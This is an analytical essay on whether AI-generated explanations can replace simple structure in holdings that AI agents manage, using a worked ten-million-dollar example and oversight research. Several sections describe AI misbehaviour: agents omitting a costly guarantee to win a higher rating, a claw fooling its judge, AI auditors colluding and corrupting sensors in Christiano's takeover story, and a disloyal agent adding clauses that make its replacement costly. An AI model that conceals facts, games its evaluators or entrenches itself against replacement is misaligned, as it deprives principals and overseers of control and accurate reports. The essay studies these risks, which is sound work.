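# Can AI-generated explanations replace simple structure in what AI agents hold?

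## Agent-built holdings and the two ways to keep them understandable

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as placing orders, moving money and accepting contract terms. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, a term from law and economics. The holding is everything the agent controls or owes for the principal. It includes companies, bank accounts and assets, as well as things that are easier to overlook, such as debts, contracts and guarantees (promises to pay somebody else's debt if the borrower does not).

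An agent that is free to structure a holding as it likes may build one that its principal cannot understand. One remedy is a simplicity rule, which requires the agent to keep the structure plain enough for the principal to inspect directly, even where a more complex one would earn more. The other is to allow any structure that comes with an explainer, an AI system that describes the holding to the principal in ordinary language. The explainer may be the agent itself, a copy of it, or a separate system from a different developer. A principal who relies on an explainer has only mediated comprehension of the holding, since everything they know about it comes from the explainer's description. If mediated comprehension were as good as direct inspection, any earnings given up under a simplicity rule would be wasted.

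An explanation may describe the holding (this company owes that bank 15 million dollars) or the agent's reasons for building it that way (the bank offered a lower rate). Contracts and share registers record the holding, so anyone with enough time can check a description of it against them. The agent's reasons are harder to establish. The Law Commission of England and Wales points out in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that one can ask a human official which factors went into a decision, but it may be impossible to tell from an AI system's inner workings how it reached its output.

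### What agents can do with money, and who owns it

By late 2026 agents handle real money on a large scale, though mostly in simple ways. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September. A customer can type an order to buy 200 dollars of Ford stock, or set up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold. The agent gets a dedicated account, the customer can cap how much it trades at a time, and confirmation before each trade is optional. More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts through an earlier, more technical tool, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day. If those accounts produced all of that traffic, each averaged some 200 transactions a day, and few people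 would keep the confirmation step on for long at that rate. Interactive Brokers, another brokerage, lets eligible clients authorise an outside AI system to submit stock and option orders without the client approving each one. The system trades inside an "AI Partition" that the client funds from the main account.

Shopping has moved the same way, a little more cautiously. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a wallet from the payments firm MoonPay that a Claude or ChatGPT agent can spend from at any merchant equipped to deal with agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet followed in November. With this wallet, the user reviews the items and the total and approves every purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, categories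 or time periods they set beforehand.

When a user approves a general instruction instead of each purchase, someone has to be able to prove what the instruction was. A payment mandate, a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy and pay for, provides that proof. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for AP2, a system that Google announced, has two modes. In "human present" mode, the user sees the exact purchase and signs it. In "human not present" mode, the user signs a set of constraints, the agent later assembles a purchase and signs it with its own key, and the merchant's software checks the purchase against the constraints. The specification treats the shopping agent as "a potential attacker" and requires the consent screen to run on deterministic code, without a language model. Because a shopping basket is short, the user in the first mode can read the purchase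 itself instead of an AI system's account of it.

None of these products makes the agent an owner. Owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued all require legal personality, according to a Law Commission passage reproduced in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025). AI systems do not have legal personality in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on English private law, said the same in July 2026 and added that AI systems cannot themselves be liable, according to the law firm Freshfields. The position is the same in American law. An analysis of agent wallets on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, says that AI can manage assets but cannot own them, and that the law must attribute whatever an agent does to a person or company.

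Some legislatures want to write this into law. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted statutes denying AI systems personhood. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) describes an Ohio bill that would expressly bar them from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business. Delaware is moving in the other direction, with a draft law for companies that an AI system runs alone. The draft is due before the state legislature in January 2027. Even then, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (Fasken, 2026), the company would own the property, and a human or another company would be its member, which is roughly a shareholder.

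According to the Mondaq analysis, a contract that an agent accepts under a broad instruction may bind the principal even if no human approved it. People can therefore acquire assets and obligations without knowing about them.

### Why a loyal agent builds complicated structures

Even an entirely loyal agent, one that pursues only the principal's goal, could produce a tangled structure. The user goals in Mondaq's list include "Maximize yield", "Reduce expenses" and "Optimize treasury management". None of these goals specifies a structure, yet structure is one of the main means of reaching them.

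Limited liability is the most obvious example. A company's creditors can normally claim only the company's own assets, so a cautious investor puts each risky venture in a separate company. If the delivery business fails, the investor still keeps the apartment block. Twenty ventures then need twenty companies, and a parent company to own them. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, imagines agents that create hundreds of companies, each with its own limited liability. He is worried about companies with no human behind them, and he presents the scenario as exploratory. But the incentive he describes applies just as well to an agent that works for a law-abiding investor and files the papers in that investor's name. The paperwork would not slow the agent much either. Knobel notes that one can incorporate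 a company in Estonia online in under two hours. At that pace, sixty companies, one after another, would take less than five days.

Tax also gives agents a reason to create more entities. Rates on the same income differ between countries and between legal forms within one country, so an agent that compares them all will sometimes find that it can lower the tax by moving a loan or a patent to another company. A bank may also prefer to lend against a building that is the only asset of a company with no other creditors, and may charge even less interest if the parent company guarantees the debt.

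Hedging means paying for protection against a loss, using contracts that pay out only under certain conditions. Investors can also earn fees by taking the other side of these contracts. In a sample instruction from Interactive Brokers, the client tells the AI system to sell 30-day covered calls whenever a stock's expected volatility reaches a high level. The client collects a fee immediately, and the buyer gets the right to buy, at a fixed price, shares the client already owns. This trade is common and fairly tame, but it obliges the client to sell the shares if the buyer exercises that right, and a single instruction can keep creating such conditional obligations.

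Each of these steps can be sensible by itself, but the goal includes no penalty for the confusion they add up to. Let *r(s)* be the return that the agent expects from a structure *s*, and let *c(s)* be some measure of how complicated *s* is. An agent with an open-ended goal picks the structure with the highest *r(s)*, regardless of *c(s)*. Under a simplicity rule, it picks the structure with the highest *r(s)* among those for which *c(s)* is at most some limit *k*. The rule reduces the expected return by the gap between the two maxima, which is never negative because the agent is choosing from a subset of the same structures.

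The rule's cost will vary from case to case, and these figures only illustrate the scale. If complexity raised the annual return from 6 to 7 per cent, 10 million dollars would grow over five years to 14.03 million instead of 13.38 million, so the rule would cost the principal about 643,000 dollars.

An advocate of simplicity can fairly reply that *r(s)* is the agent's own forecast. Sixty companies need accounts, annual filings and bank relationships. If the agent underestimates those costs, or overestimates its ability to keep track of what it has created, the plain structure may earn more than the intricate one. This lowers the probable cost of the rule, perhaps by a lot, but does not bring it to zero in every case. Limited liability and hedges do protect people, and a principal who forbids them gives up that protection, so it is worth seriously considering whether to keep the structure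 and add an explainer.

### Counting structure

A holding is structurally simple if it has few parts, few links between them and few obligations that arise only under certain conditions. Much of this can be counted. Regulators of banks and of securitisation, the bundling of loans into tradable securities, have written simplicity requirements for their own fields. Four counts cover most of what matters for an agent's holding.

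Entities are the legally distinct bodies in the holding, such as companies, partnerships and trusts. Layers are the ownership steps on the longest chain between the principal and an asset. Adding a single layer changes what an outsider can find out, as Knobel shows with a shoe business. If an individual owns the company that sells the shoes, most commercial registers are enough to identify the owner. If a second company sits between them, the register gives only that company's name, and the outsider needs further records to identify the individual.

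Links are ties between pairs of entities, such as shareholdings, loans, service contracts and guarantees. With *n* entities there are *n(n − 1)/2* possible pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of entities. Sixty companies form 1,770 pairs, and 120 companies form 7,140. Most pairs in a real group have no links, but a reader who wants to be sure of that has to check each one.

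Conditional obligations, such as the covered call or a guarantee, take effect only if some event occurs. They are the hardest to understand because each one may or may not be active at a given moment. Ten of them allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of active and dormant, and twenty allow more than a million. The number of plausible combinations is smaller, since one event often triggers several obligations at once. That doesn't help the principal much, because an event like a fall in property prices that triggers six obligations on the same morning is the kind they need to know about.

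The four counts don't always rise together. Sixty companies that each own one debt-free flat are tedious to review but not very hard to understand, while a single company that has sold the wrong option can ruin its owner. An index fund may contain shares in thousands of businesses, but it should count as one item because a buyer who has paid for a fund share outright can lose only the purchase price. The buyer isn't liable for those businesses' debts or contracts. The counts should cover only the part of the web through which obligations can reach the principal.

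A principal who inspects a simple holding directly still relies on a description, such as a bank statement or an entry in a public register. But the bank and the registrar did not design the holding, they follow fixed formats, and they are accountable if the figures are false. An explainer may lack all three of these safeguards.

### Ten million dollars, arranged in two ways

Suppose a principal gives an agent $10 million and asks it to grow the money over five years.

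In version A, the agent sets up one company with 12 positions, each a single investment such as a fund or a bond. The principal can read the whole holding on one statement and look up every line in an evening.

In version B, the agent builds 60 companies, which form 1,770 possible pairs, and 400 contracts. At half an hour per contract, the principal would need 200 hours, or five full working weeks, to read them all, and would then still have to work out how they interact. One of the contracts guarantees a subsidiary's loan of 15 million dollars. It makes the parent company liable for the loan if the collateral, which the lender may seize if the subsidiary defaults, falls in value by 20 per cent.

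That contract undoes the main benefit of having separate companies, which is that the parent can lose at most what it put into the subsidiary. Without the contract, the lender could only take the collateral and pursue the subsidiary. Now it can also turn to the parent for a debt 1.5 times the principal's entire original stake. The parent's final loss depends on what the collateral sells for, but the parent may have to find the cash long before that sale, by selling other assets in a falling market. The agent may have agreed to this without any bad motive, perhaps because the guarantee cut the interest rate by a percentage point and the agent judged a 20 per cent fall unlikely.

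Instead of reading the 400 contracts, the principal reads a two-page summary from an explainer. Every sentence in it is true, but it omits the guarantee. For example, it might correctly say that the group's borrowing is in its subsidiaries. At 500 words a page, the summary averages two and a half words per contract, so it had to leave out nearly everything, and a reader could not tell from its length alone that anything had gone wrong.

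Version B is a projection that goes well beyond what the products of late 2026 are for. Those products give agents access to brokerage orders, cards and balances, not corporate groups. But Version B requires only legal devices that human advisers already use every day.

### What the principal needs understanding for

A principal needs to understand a holding only in order to do four things with it. An explanation can replace a simple structure only to the extent that it lets the principal do them.

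The principal has to be able to predict what the holding will do. In version A, the principal can calculate the effect of a 20 per cent fall in property prices by finding the positions that contain property and multiplying. In version B, the same fall activates the guarantee, and the outcome depends on a contract rather than on a price. A principal who has read only the summary would expect one subsidiary to have a bad year, and would be wrong about which company pays and wrong by millions of dollars. Even a good explanation of the agent's strategy, including why it took out the loan, would not have helped, because prediction requires facts about the holding.

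Noticing a mistake is a different skill, and it includes noticing that the instruction itself was wrong. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for 5,000 dollars. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that signed mandates would not catch this, because a signature can prove what the user authorised but not that the agent interpreted the user's wishes correctly. She founded an AI company and has an interest in the problem, but her argument holds regardless.

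The family finds out when it arrives at the hotel, but the principal in version B only finds out when the collateral falls. The fault may lie in the principal's instruction, which asked for growth but set no limit on borrowing. A principal who came across the guarantee in year one might well realise that they had never told the agent how much they could bear to lose. That is hard to learn by questioning an explainer, because the principal would have to suspect a guarantee before asking about one. In a related point, the Law Commission writes in *AI and the Law* that when public authorities must give reasons for a decision, those reasons should enable a person affected to assess whether the decision is valid and open to challenge.

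A principal who notices something wrong will want to veto or correct that part and leave the rest alone. Payment products already support this well for single purchases. The Paypers' *Rain launches Agent Vaults for AI agent payments* describes a bakery owner who puts 5,000 dollars in a vault, allows the agent to pay only suppliers, and requires approval for payments above 1,500 dollars. Supplier bills of 640 and 800 dollars go through, and a 2,400-dollar equipment purchase waits for the owner. The owner can easily veto that purchase because refusing it doesn't affect the bakery's other orders.

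To correct one part of a corporate structure safely, a principal has to know what other parts depend on it. Suppose the agent in version B has also bought a hedge that pays out when the collateral loses value, to have cash ready if the lender calls on the guarantee. The hedge costs money every month. Judging by the summary, it protects one subsidiary against a loss that the group could absorb, so a thrifty principal might order the agent to cancel it. The order would be clear, lawful and within the principal's rights, but it would remove the only thing protecting the parent's other assets from a call on the guarantee.

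Last, the principal must be able to take the holding apart without the agent's help, because the provider may withdraw its model or the principal may stop trusting the agent. Current products let the user shut the agent off. The payments firm Wirex gives its agent Navoka its own bank account number, debit card and digital-currency wallets, and The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent* reports that a kill switch lets the user freeze the card and disconnect linked assistants. Each agent runs on an isolated machine, which Wirex erases if the user revokes access, and an audit trail records who approved each payment. For a debit card, these controls are enough to end the agent's role cleanly.

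A corporate group's obligations continue after the agent managing it is shut down. Loans still fall due, options expire, and sixty sets of annual accounts need filing. If the agent held the only full record of how the companies fit together, erasing its machine would destroy that record. Fasken reports that critics of the Delaware draft have asked a similar question about AI-run companies, namely what happens to the contracts and obligations such a company has created if the authorities shut it down for misbehaviour. In version A, the principal phones the broker, sells 12 positions and closes one company. In version B, somebody has to work out the right order of operations from the documents, because a sale that looks harmless may breach the terms of a loan three companies away. An explainer could help a great deal with this if it still works and can still be trusted by then. If it is a copy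 of the agent, the principal's reason for switching off the agent is also a reason to doubt the explainer.

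## The argument that an AI explainer recreates the oversight problem

Overseeing an AI system means checking its work well enough to catch mistakes and bad faith. This gets harder as the work goes beyond what the overseer can judge, which is when an explainer is supposed to help. A sceptic can object that the overseer now has two systems to check and no better way of checking either.

1. The principal cannot judge the holding directly.
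2. So the principal cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one by comparing it with the holding.
3. So a principal who relies on the explanation is trusting the explainer.
4. Trust in the explainer needs the same grounds as trust in the agent.
5. A further AI system that vouches for the explainer needs those grounds too, so adding it only moves the question.

This is a regress argument, in which every source of assurance needs another to support it. If the argument is sound, a principal can learn something reliable from an explanation only with good grounds for trusting the explainer. But the principal would then have equally good grounds for trusting the agent, and would hardly need an explainer.

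### Christiano's story about auditors

Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), illustrates the regress in a work of fiction, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, machine-learning systems run the factories, write the code and choose the investments, relying partly on audits that other such systems produce. At first people can follow what is going on. Later the case for an investment depends on forecasts that nobody can evaluate, and people judge by results instead. They see that shareholders get paid and that the numbers in investors' accounts go up.

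In one accident, the narrator's AI adviser puts money into a Ponzi scheme, which the narrator discovers when trying to withdraw it. In another, the narrator's factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and it reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. Society fixes these faults quite competently. Developers penalise systems for fraud discovered later, add cameras and other sensors, and audit the auditors.

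Meanwhile the economy keeps getting more complicated, and most people no longer understand what they are invested in or why. Human chief executives can talk as if they understood their companies because AI assistants supply the talking points, and everyone has a powerful AI tutor to explain the world. So everyone in the story has plenty of explanations. But when someone alleges a problem, one set of AI auditors finds nothing wrong. Another set, which developers have trained to be more sceptical, always reports a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find large numbers of robots they can't understand, and they can follow a component along the supply chain without learning what it is for. Eventually the machines corrupt the sensors, the reports stay favourable, and humans end up dead or powerless.

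Christiano's story assumes that alignment is harder than he expected, that society handles AI more competently and that the outcome is worse, and he put it at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It illustrates what a regress could look like, but it was not his forecast and does not show that a regress is likely. The auditors in the story also fail because their training rewarded them for a certain kind of verdict. If developers in the story knew how to train an auditor to report honestly, one such auditor could end the confusion, although people would still have to identify it.

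### Whether the principal really cannot judge the holding

This is an exaggeration for version B. A lawyer charging 400 dollars an hour would take 200 hours to read the 400 contracts, which would cost 80,000 dollars. In the earlier illustration, complexity earned the principal an extra 643,000 dollars over five years, so the principal could pay for a complete human reading and keep most of the gain. If the agent replaced a quarter of the contracts every year, reading the new ones would cost another 20,000 dollars a year. Working out how the contracts interact would cost more, perhaps much more, but lawyers and accountants know how to do it.

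The more an agent holds and the faster it rearranges it, the more work a human reader must do to keep up, and past some point no human could. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), a talk given two years after the story, describes a world where this has become normal. AI systems in that world have seen far more data about their own domains than any person has, think quickly, and are very numerous, so people find it harder to understand what is going on and to intervene. Other AI systems then do most of the monitoring of AI systems.

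He did not think this was bad in itself. He said he has no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trusts that somebody had reasons for setting it up as they did. Even his optimistic scenarios include good AI systems that keep bad ones in check. The danger he sees is that everyone then depends on those systems being trustworthy. His acceptance of some trust is a useful correction to the regress argument, which can make any reliance on trust look like a failure. People trust surgeons and pilots without being able to judge their work, and mostly benefit from it, but their grounds for trust don't come from the surgeons and pilots themselves.

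### What a client without expertise can judge

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, gives reasons to doubt that a principal who never compares the explanation with the contracts can recognise a good explainer by its clarity, consistency and patience with follow-up questions. He starts from a comic sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent, and an expert tries in vain to explain that nobody can draw them. His subject is alignment research, but the argument applies to any mental work that clients could not do themselves.

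The expert may hide the problems, because clients pay for work that looks right to them. The client and expert may also each wrongly believe they have understood the other. A well-meaning expert may skip the confused parts of the order and guess wrongly at what the client wanted. The client often doesn't notice these failures, so can't correct them by trial and error. Switching to another expert doesn't help much, since the client needs some expertise to tell a real expert from someone who is confident but incompetent.

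Wentworth considers whether better design could fill the gap. Pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the flap lever next to it, and adding a small rubber wheel to the gear lever solved the problem. But the designer had to know which mistake to prevent. A dashboard with a warning light for guarantees would have saved the principal in version B, provided that its designer had thought of guarantees. Wentworth prefers that clients learn something about the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. That seems right for holdings. The summary in version B correctly stated that the group's borrowing was in its subsidiaries. A principal who knew that a parent company can guarantee a subsidiary's debts would have known to ask whether this parent had done so.

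A reviewer commenting beneath the post concedes some points but objects that Wentworth leaves out the main source of hope, which is that validating an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, someone who had solved the alignment problem would be no more likely to convince people than someone who had not, and this does not seem to be the case. The reviewer also suggests training an AI system to explain its answers as usefully as possible for its audience, but raises two doubts. Amateurs could not test whether the training had carried over to the real task, and a reckless organisation might consult its own AI system and follow the reckless plan it proposed.

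Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, guessed that his disagreement with Christiano stems from the same question of whether solutions are generally easy to verify. When he assumes they are, most of his other views change to match Christiano's.

### Checking can be easier than building

In some fields, checking an answer is easier than finding it. A computer may be unable to find the two prime factors of a very long number, but it can multiply two proposed factors almost instantly to check them. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* warns against generalising from such cases, arguing that the intuition comes from problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Questions about a holding may not belong to that class. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a similar distinction between kinds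 of research that are easier and harder to evaluate.

It is easier to check an explainer's claim that a holding includes something than its claim that the holding includes nothing else. If the explainer states that the parent guarantees a loan of 15 million dollars, it can cite the contract and the clause, and the principal can confirm the claim in half an hour. But no single page can prove that the parent has given no other guarantee, so somebody has to go through the other 399 contracts and then make sure that there is no 401st. The summary in version B contained only true sentences but was misleading because of what it omitted, and a principal who checked every sentence against its source would have found no error. Completeness is easy to check only where the law or the structure makes it so, for example if guarantees had no force until they appeared in a public register.

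Work is also harder to evaluate when the person or system doing it is aiming for a good evaluation. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* makes this objection to outsourcing research to AI, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. A search for plans that look promising to a reviewer will also find plans that fool the reviewer.

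Tallinn and Ngo's *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* describes an experimental example of this. A human rewarded an AI system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Someone in the room would have seen the trick, but the human judge had only the camera image, much as the principal has only the summary. This simple experiment provides little evidence of how often a capable explainer would mislead anyone, but it shows that an easy judgement can fail when the system under review influences what the judge sees.

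### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 Christiano named a related difficulty the informed oversight problem. It arises even when the overseer is smarter than the system it oversees. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a strong agent *B* oversees a weak agent *A*. *A* produces an action *y* and receives a reward *B(y)*, and *B* wants that reward to make *A* do its best to maximise *U(y)*, the action's real value to *B*. This works if *B(y)* is an efficient estimate of *U(y)* relative to *A*, meaning that *A* cannot predict where the reward will be too high or too low. If *A* can predict the errors, it can exploit them. *A* can often predict them because it has information about how it produced *y* that *B* may lack, despite being smarter.

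In version B, for example, the guarantee cuts the interest rate on 15 million dollars by one percentage point, which saves 150,000 dollars a year. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each year that the lender calls on the guarantee, and that a call costs the parent 6 million dollars on average. The expected cost is then 180,000 dollars a year, so the principal loses 30,000 dollars a year on average, not counting the hardship in a year when the lender calls. An overseer who sees the lower interest bill but not the guarantee scores the deal at plus 150,000 dollars, so an agent whose training rewarded high scores would sign it.

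One natural repair is to reward the explanation as well as the action. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines an idea of Christiano's, in which the agent receives the overseer's rating of its action plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the principal would give the loan 10 points without knowing about the guarantee and 4 points if they knew, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 3. The agent then scores 10 if it stays silent about the guarantee and 7 if it discloses it. Disclosure would score higher only if the bonus were more than 6, and whoever awards the bonus has to know what there was to disclose.

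However, the overseer may not have to check everything. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes to deter concealment with a small chance of detection and a large penalty. If the principal's lawyer reads 20 of the 400 contracts at random each year, the chance of finding one hidden guarantee is 1 in 20, so the penalty has to exceed 3 million dollars to outweigh a gain of 150,000. For an AI system, the penalty would probably be a number in its training. The proposal depends on the strong assumptions that the overseer can specify a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment, and that the agent correctly anticipates the penalty. The penalty would not deter an agent that left the guarantee out by mistake, although the lawyer might still find it, since reading 20 contracts they haven't read before each year would cover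 a quarter of the 400 in five years.

### Whether an explainer needs as much trust as the agent

The weakest step in the regress argument is the claim that trusting the explainer requires the same grounds as trusting the agent. An agent has to forecast markets, choose among structures, negotiate with lenders and refrain from misusing the money, while an explainer may only have to read contracts and report what is in them. The explainer needs no access to the bank account and no target for returns, and it can be much less capable.

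The explainer is also easier to test than the agent. A developer can take a thousand contracts in which lawyers have already marked every guarantee, run the explainer on them and count how many guarantees it misses. Nobody can test an agent's five-year plan this way, because the result takes five years and depends partly on luck. Tallinn and Ngo distinguish supervision tools, which help a person supervise, from what they call recursive supervision, in which one AI delegate supervises another. A contract reader that only lists guarantees is close to being a tool, and a principal could have good reason to trust it but none to trust the agent.

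To reduce 400 contracts to a two-page explanation, the explainer has to go beyond listing guarantees and decide which facts matter to this principal. It needs some idea of how likely a 20 per cent fall in property prices is, which company would pay, and how large a loss the principal could bear. The agent had to make much the same judgements. A helpful summary therefore requires more of the trust that was in question to begin with, while the explainer that is easiest to test produces a long and rather dull list. Test results are also a less reliable guide to how well the explainer handles contracts that an agent writes itself, especially if the agent gains when the explainer misses something.

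### Where the regress can stop

Adding ever more AI supervisors would not solve the oversight problem, and there is some evidence that oversight fails when humans stop taking part. Tallinn and Ngo discuss reward models, which learn to imitate human ratings and then replace the human rater. In early experiments, these models made a small amount of human feedback go surprisingly far. But once humans stopped supplying new ratings, the systems in training eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward models still scored highly. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, also depends on people. It works only as well as the debaters can find flaws in deceptive arguments and the judge can assess accusations of deception. The sceptical auditors in Christiano's story failed because no human could assess their accusations.

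The chain can also end in facts that the principal learns from somebody else, without going through the agent or the explainer. The bank will confirm a balance, and a lender will answer a letter asking whether the parent company has guaranteed any debts. The principal can withdraw a million dollars and see whether it arrives.

It does not stop everywhere. The principal needs to know which lenders to write to, and in version B the list of lenders comes from the agent. A Ponzi scheme can pay out a million dollars as long as other people keep paying in. In Christiano's story even the outside facts disappear, because machines have built the sensors and communications that carry the evidence. A holding is much easier to check than that when its lenders and banks keep their own records. The principal can test quite a lot of what the explainer reports, and each successful test gives some reason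 to believe the rest, provided the explainer could not predict which claims the principal would test.

Researchers are also looking for a stopping point inside the AI system. ARC, the research centre where Christiano was working by the end of 2021, wants to use facts about a model's learned algorithm to estimate how often the model would behave in some rare and unacceptable way, without first having to observe that behaviour in tests. Such an estimate for an explainer could support trust in it without relying on another system's assessment. ARC still lists what it would need to make the method work, so nobody can yet offer a principal this assurance.

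### The regress with loyal and disloyal systems

If agent and explainer are both loyal, the principal is right to trust them, and the regress argument is much weaker. The remaining danger comes from the principal's own instruction. A principal who asked for growth without limiting borrowing has in effect told both systems that borrowing is a detail. The explainer may then leave out the guarantee for the same reason that the agent signed it. Tallinn and Ngo want a well-aligned delegate to stay within its task, and they accept that it will not actively stop its user from making a series of bad choices. They count this as an advantage, because a system that overrules people for their own good is a larger step towards full autonomy. But a loyal explainer may therefore answer only the question it was asked.

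Adding more loyal systems with the same brief would not help, but a different brief might. If the principal asked for a list of everything that could cost them more than a tenth of their money, a loyal and competent explainer would report this guarantee, even if the principal had never heard of guarantees. The principal would still need to have thought about losses, and the original instruction suggests they had not.

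The regress argument is most serious when the agent is disloyal. If the agent supplies the records, or words the contracts so that the explainer misreads them, it can mislead even an honest explainer, as the robotic claw misled the human judge. If the explainer is a copy of the agent, or has some reason to cooperate with it, the principal may get a fluent account of a holding that does not exist. Facts from banks and lenders then matter more than anything an AI system reports.

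### A true description leaves the structure in place

Suppose the regress argument fails completely. The explainer is honest, it puts the guarantee at the top of the first page, and the principal understands every word. The principal can now predict what a fall in property prices would do and see that the instruction should have limited borrowing, but may still be unable to correct the holding.

The guarantee is a promise to the lender, so the principal cannot cancel it. The lender might release the parent in return for the higher interest rate, which would cost 150,000 dollars a year, or it might insist on repayment of the whole 15 million. If property prices are already falling, it will probably refuse to release the parent, since it wanted the guarantee for that situation. In version A, a principal who dislikes a position can sell it. Version B is harder to change because outsiders have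 acquired rights against it, and no explanation removes those rights.

People in Christiano's story face this problem well before they lose the ability to understand their situation. For a time, they could still shut down the automated economy while experts worked out what was going on. They do not, because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. Their AI systems can show them good forecasts of what would happen if they tried, but having an accurate description of their situation does not get them out of it.

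In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano compared humanity's position in such a future to that of a person who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but somehow nothing ever happens. This person cannot find out what is going on or whom to hold accountable. An honest explainer would explain what is going on and might name the subordinate who ignored the order, but it would not provide anyone else to give the order to. Christiano said delegation to AI may be hard to reverse because there may be no comparably efficient alternative, and because the systems may have taken control of the means by which people could have chosen one.

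A loyal agent does not remove the difficulty, because the lenders and option holders on the other side of its contracts owe the principal no loyalty. The agent will unwind the holding when told to, but the principal will still bear whatever costs the contracts impose. The agent may also carry out a bad order. If the principal reads about the guarantee, panics and tells the agent to sell the building at once, the agent may sell at a poor price and trigger the early repayment the principal feared.

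A disloyal agent can structure what it holds to protect its own position. For example, it might accept a loan on the condition that the full 15 million falls due if anyone replaces the manager. An honest explainer could report that clause in one sentence, but dismissing the agent would still trigger the repayment. Tallinn and Ngo similarly warn that "pulling the plug" may be harder than people assume once a capable system has amassed power, and they point to the many ways corporations have evaded oversight. Speed can also limit the value of an explanation, even when no agent is disloyal. In the Flash Crash of 2010, fairly simple trading algorithms fell into a feedback loop and sent prices crashing within minutes, too fast for an explanation to have helped shareholders much.

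A defender of explainers has two good replies. The first is that an explainer that plans the order of the exit improves the principal's control, although it does not change the price the lender charges for the exit. The second, more important, is that if the agent must explain each contract before signing it, and the principal may refuse, the principal can stop the guarantee while stopping it is still free. This control comes from the right to refuse, but the explanation contributes because the right is worth little to someone who does not understand what they are approving. The right also weakens as contracts accumulate, because a refusal may breach something the principal approved earlier.

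The control argument does not always favour simplicity. A single position can be impossible to exit if it is in a private fund that locks investors in for ten years. Sixty companies that each own one debt-free flat are tedious to wind up, but the principal can sell them one at a time, in any order, without asking a lender.

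## Whether the explanation is true and leaves nothing important out

An honest explainer can still produce a poor explanation in several ways. The two-page summary of version B correctly places the group's borrowing in its subsidiaries. Suppose the explainer adds that the agent arranged the loans this way to protect the parent company. The result is plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, because a careful adviser would protect the parent. But the summary still omits the guarantee, so it falls short on coverage, the share of the facts relevant to the principal's decision that an explanation includes. The added sentence is also not faithful to the agent's reasons, because the agent arranged the loans to get a lower interest rate and gave the lender a claim on the parent to get it.

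An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a list of all 400 contracts, with the guarantee on line 212, would have excellent coverage, but few principals would finish reading it or find it convincing.

Truth and coverage also need different checks. If *E* is the set of true facts that an explanation states and *M* is the set of facts that matter, coverage is |*E* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|. If a summary includes nine of the ten facts in *M*, its coverage is 90 per cent, but the missing fact may be a debt of 15 million dollars. A lawyer can't measure coverage until someone has read all the contracts and decided which facts belong in *M*.

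The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from research on explaining AI models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning by which a model reached its output, and they warn that researchers often confuse this with being convincing. A program trained on explanations people wrote will learn to sound like those people, whatever the underlying model was doing. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be something like a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful account of how the model reached it.

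An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judges can measure only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility is better seen as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. This concern applies to any explainer whose developers rewarded it for satisfying readers.

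### What outside records can settle

Human judges can assess an explanation much better when it describes a holding, because they can compare it with outside records. The lender has its own signed copy of the guarantee, and a custodian, a firm that holds securities for an investor, keeps a record of them.

Nothing comparable exists for the agent's reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. In one common test, they delete the part of the input that the explanation presents as decisive and check whether the decision changes.

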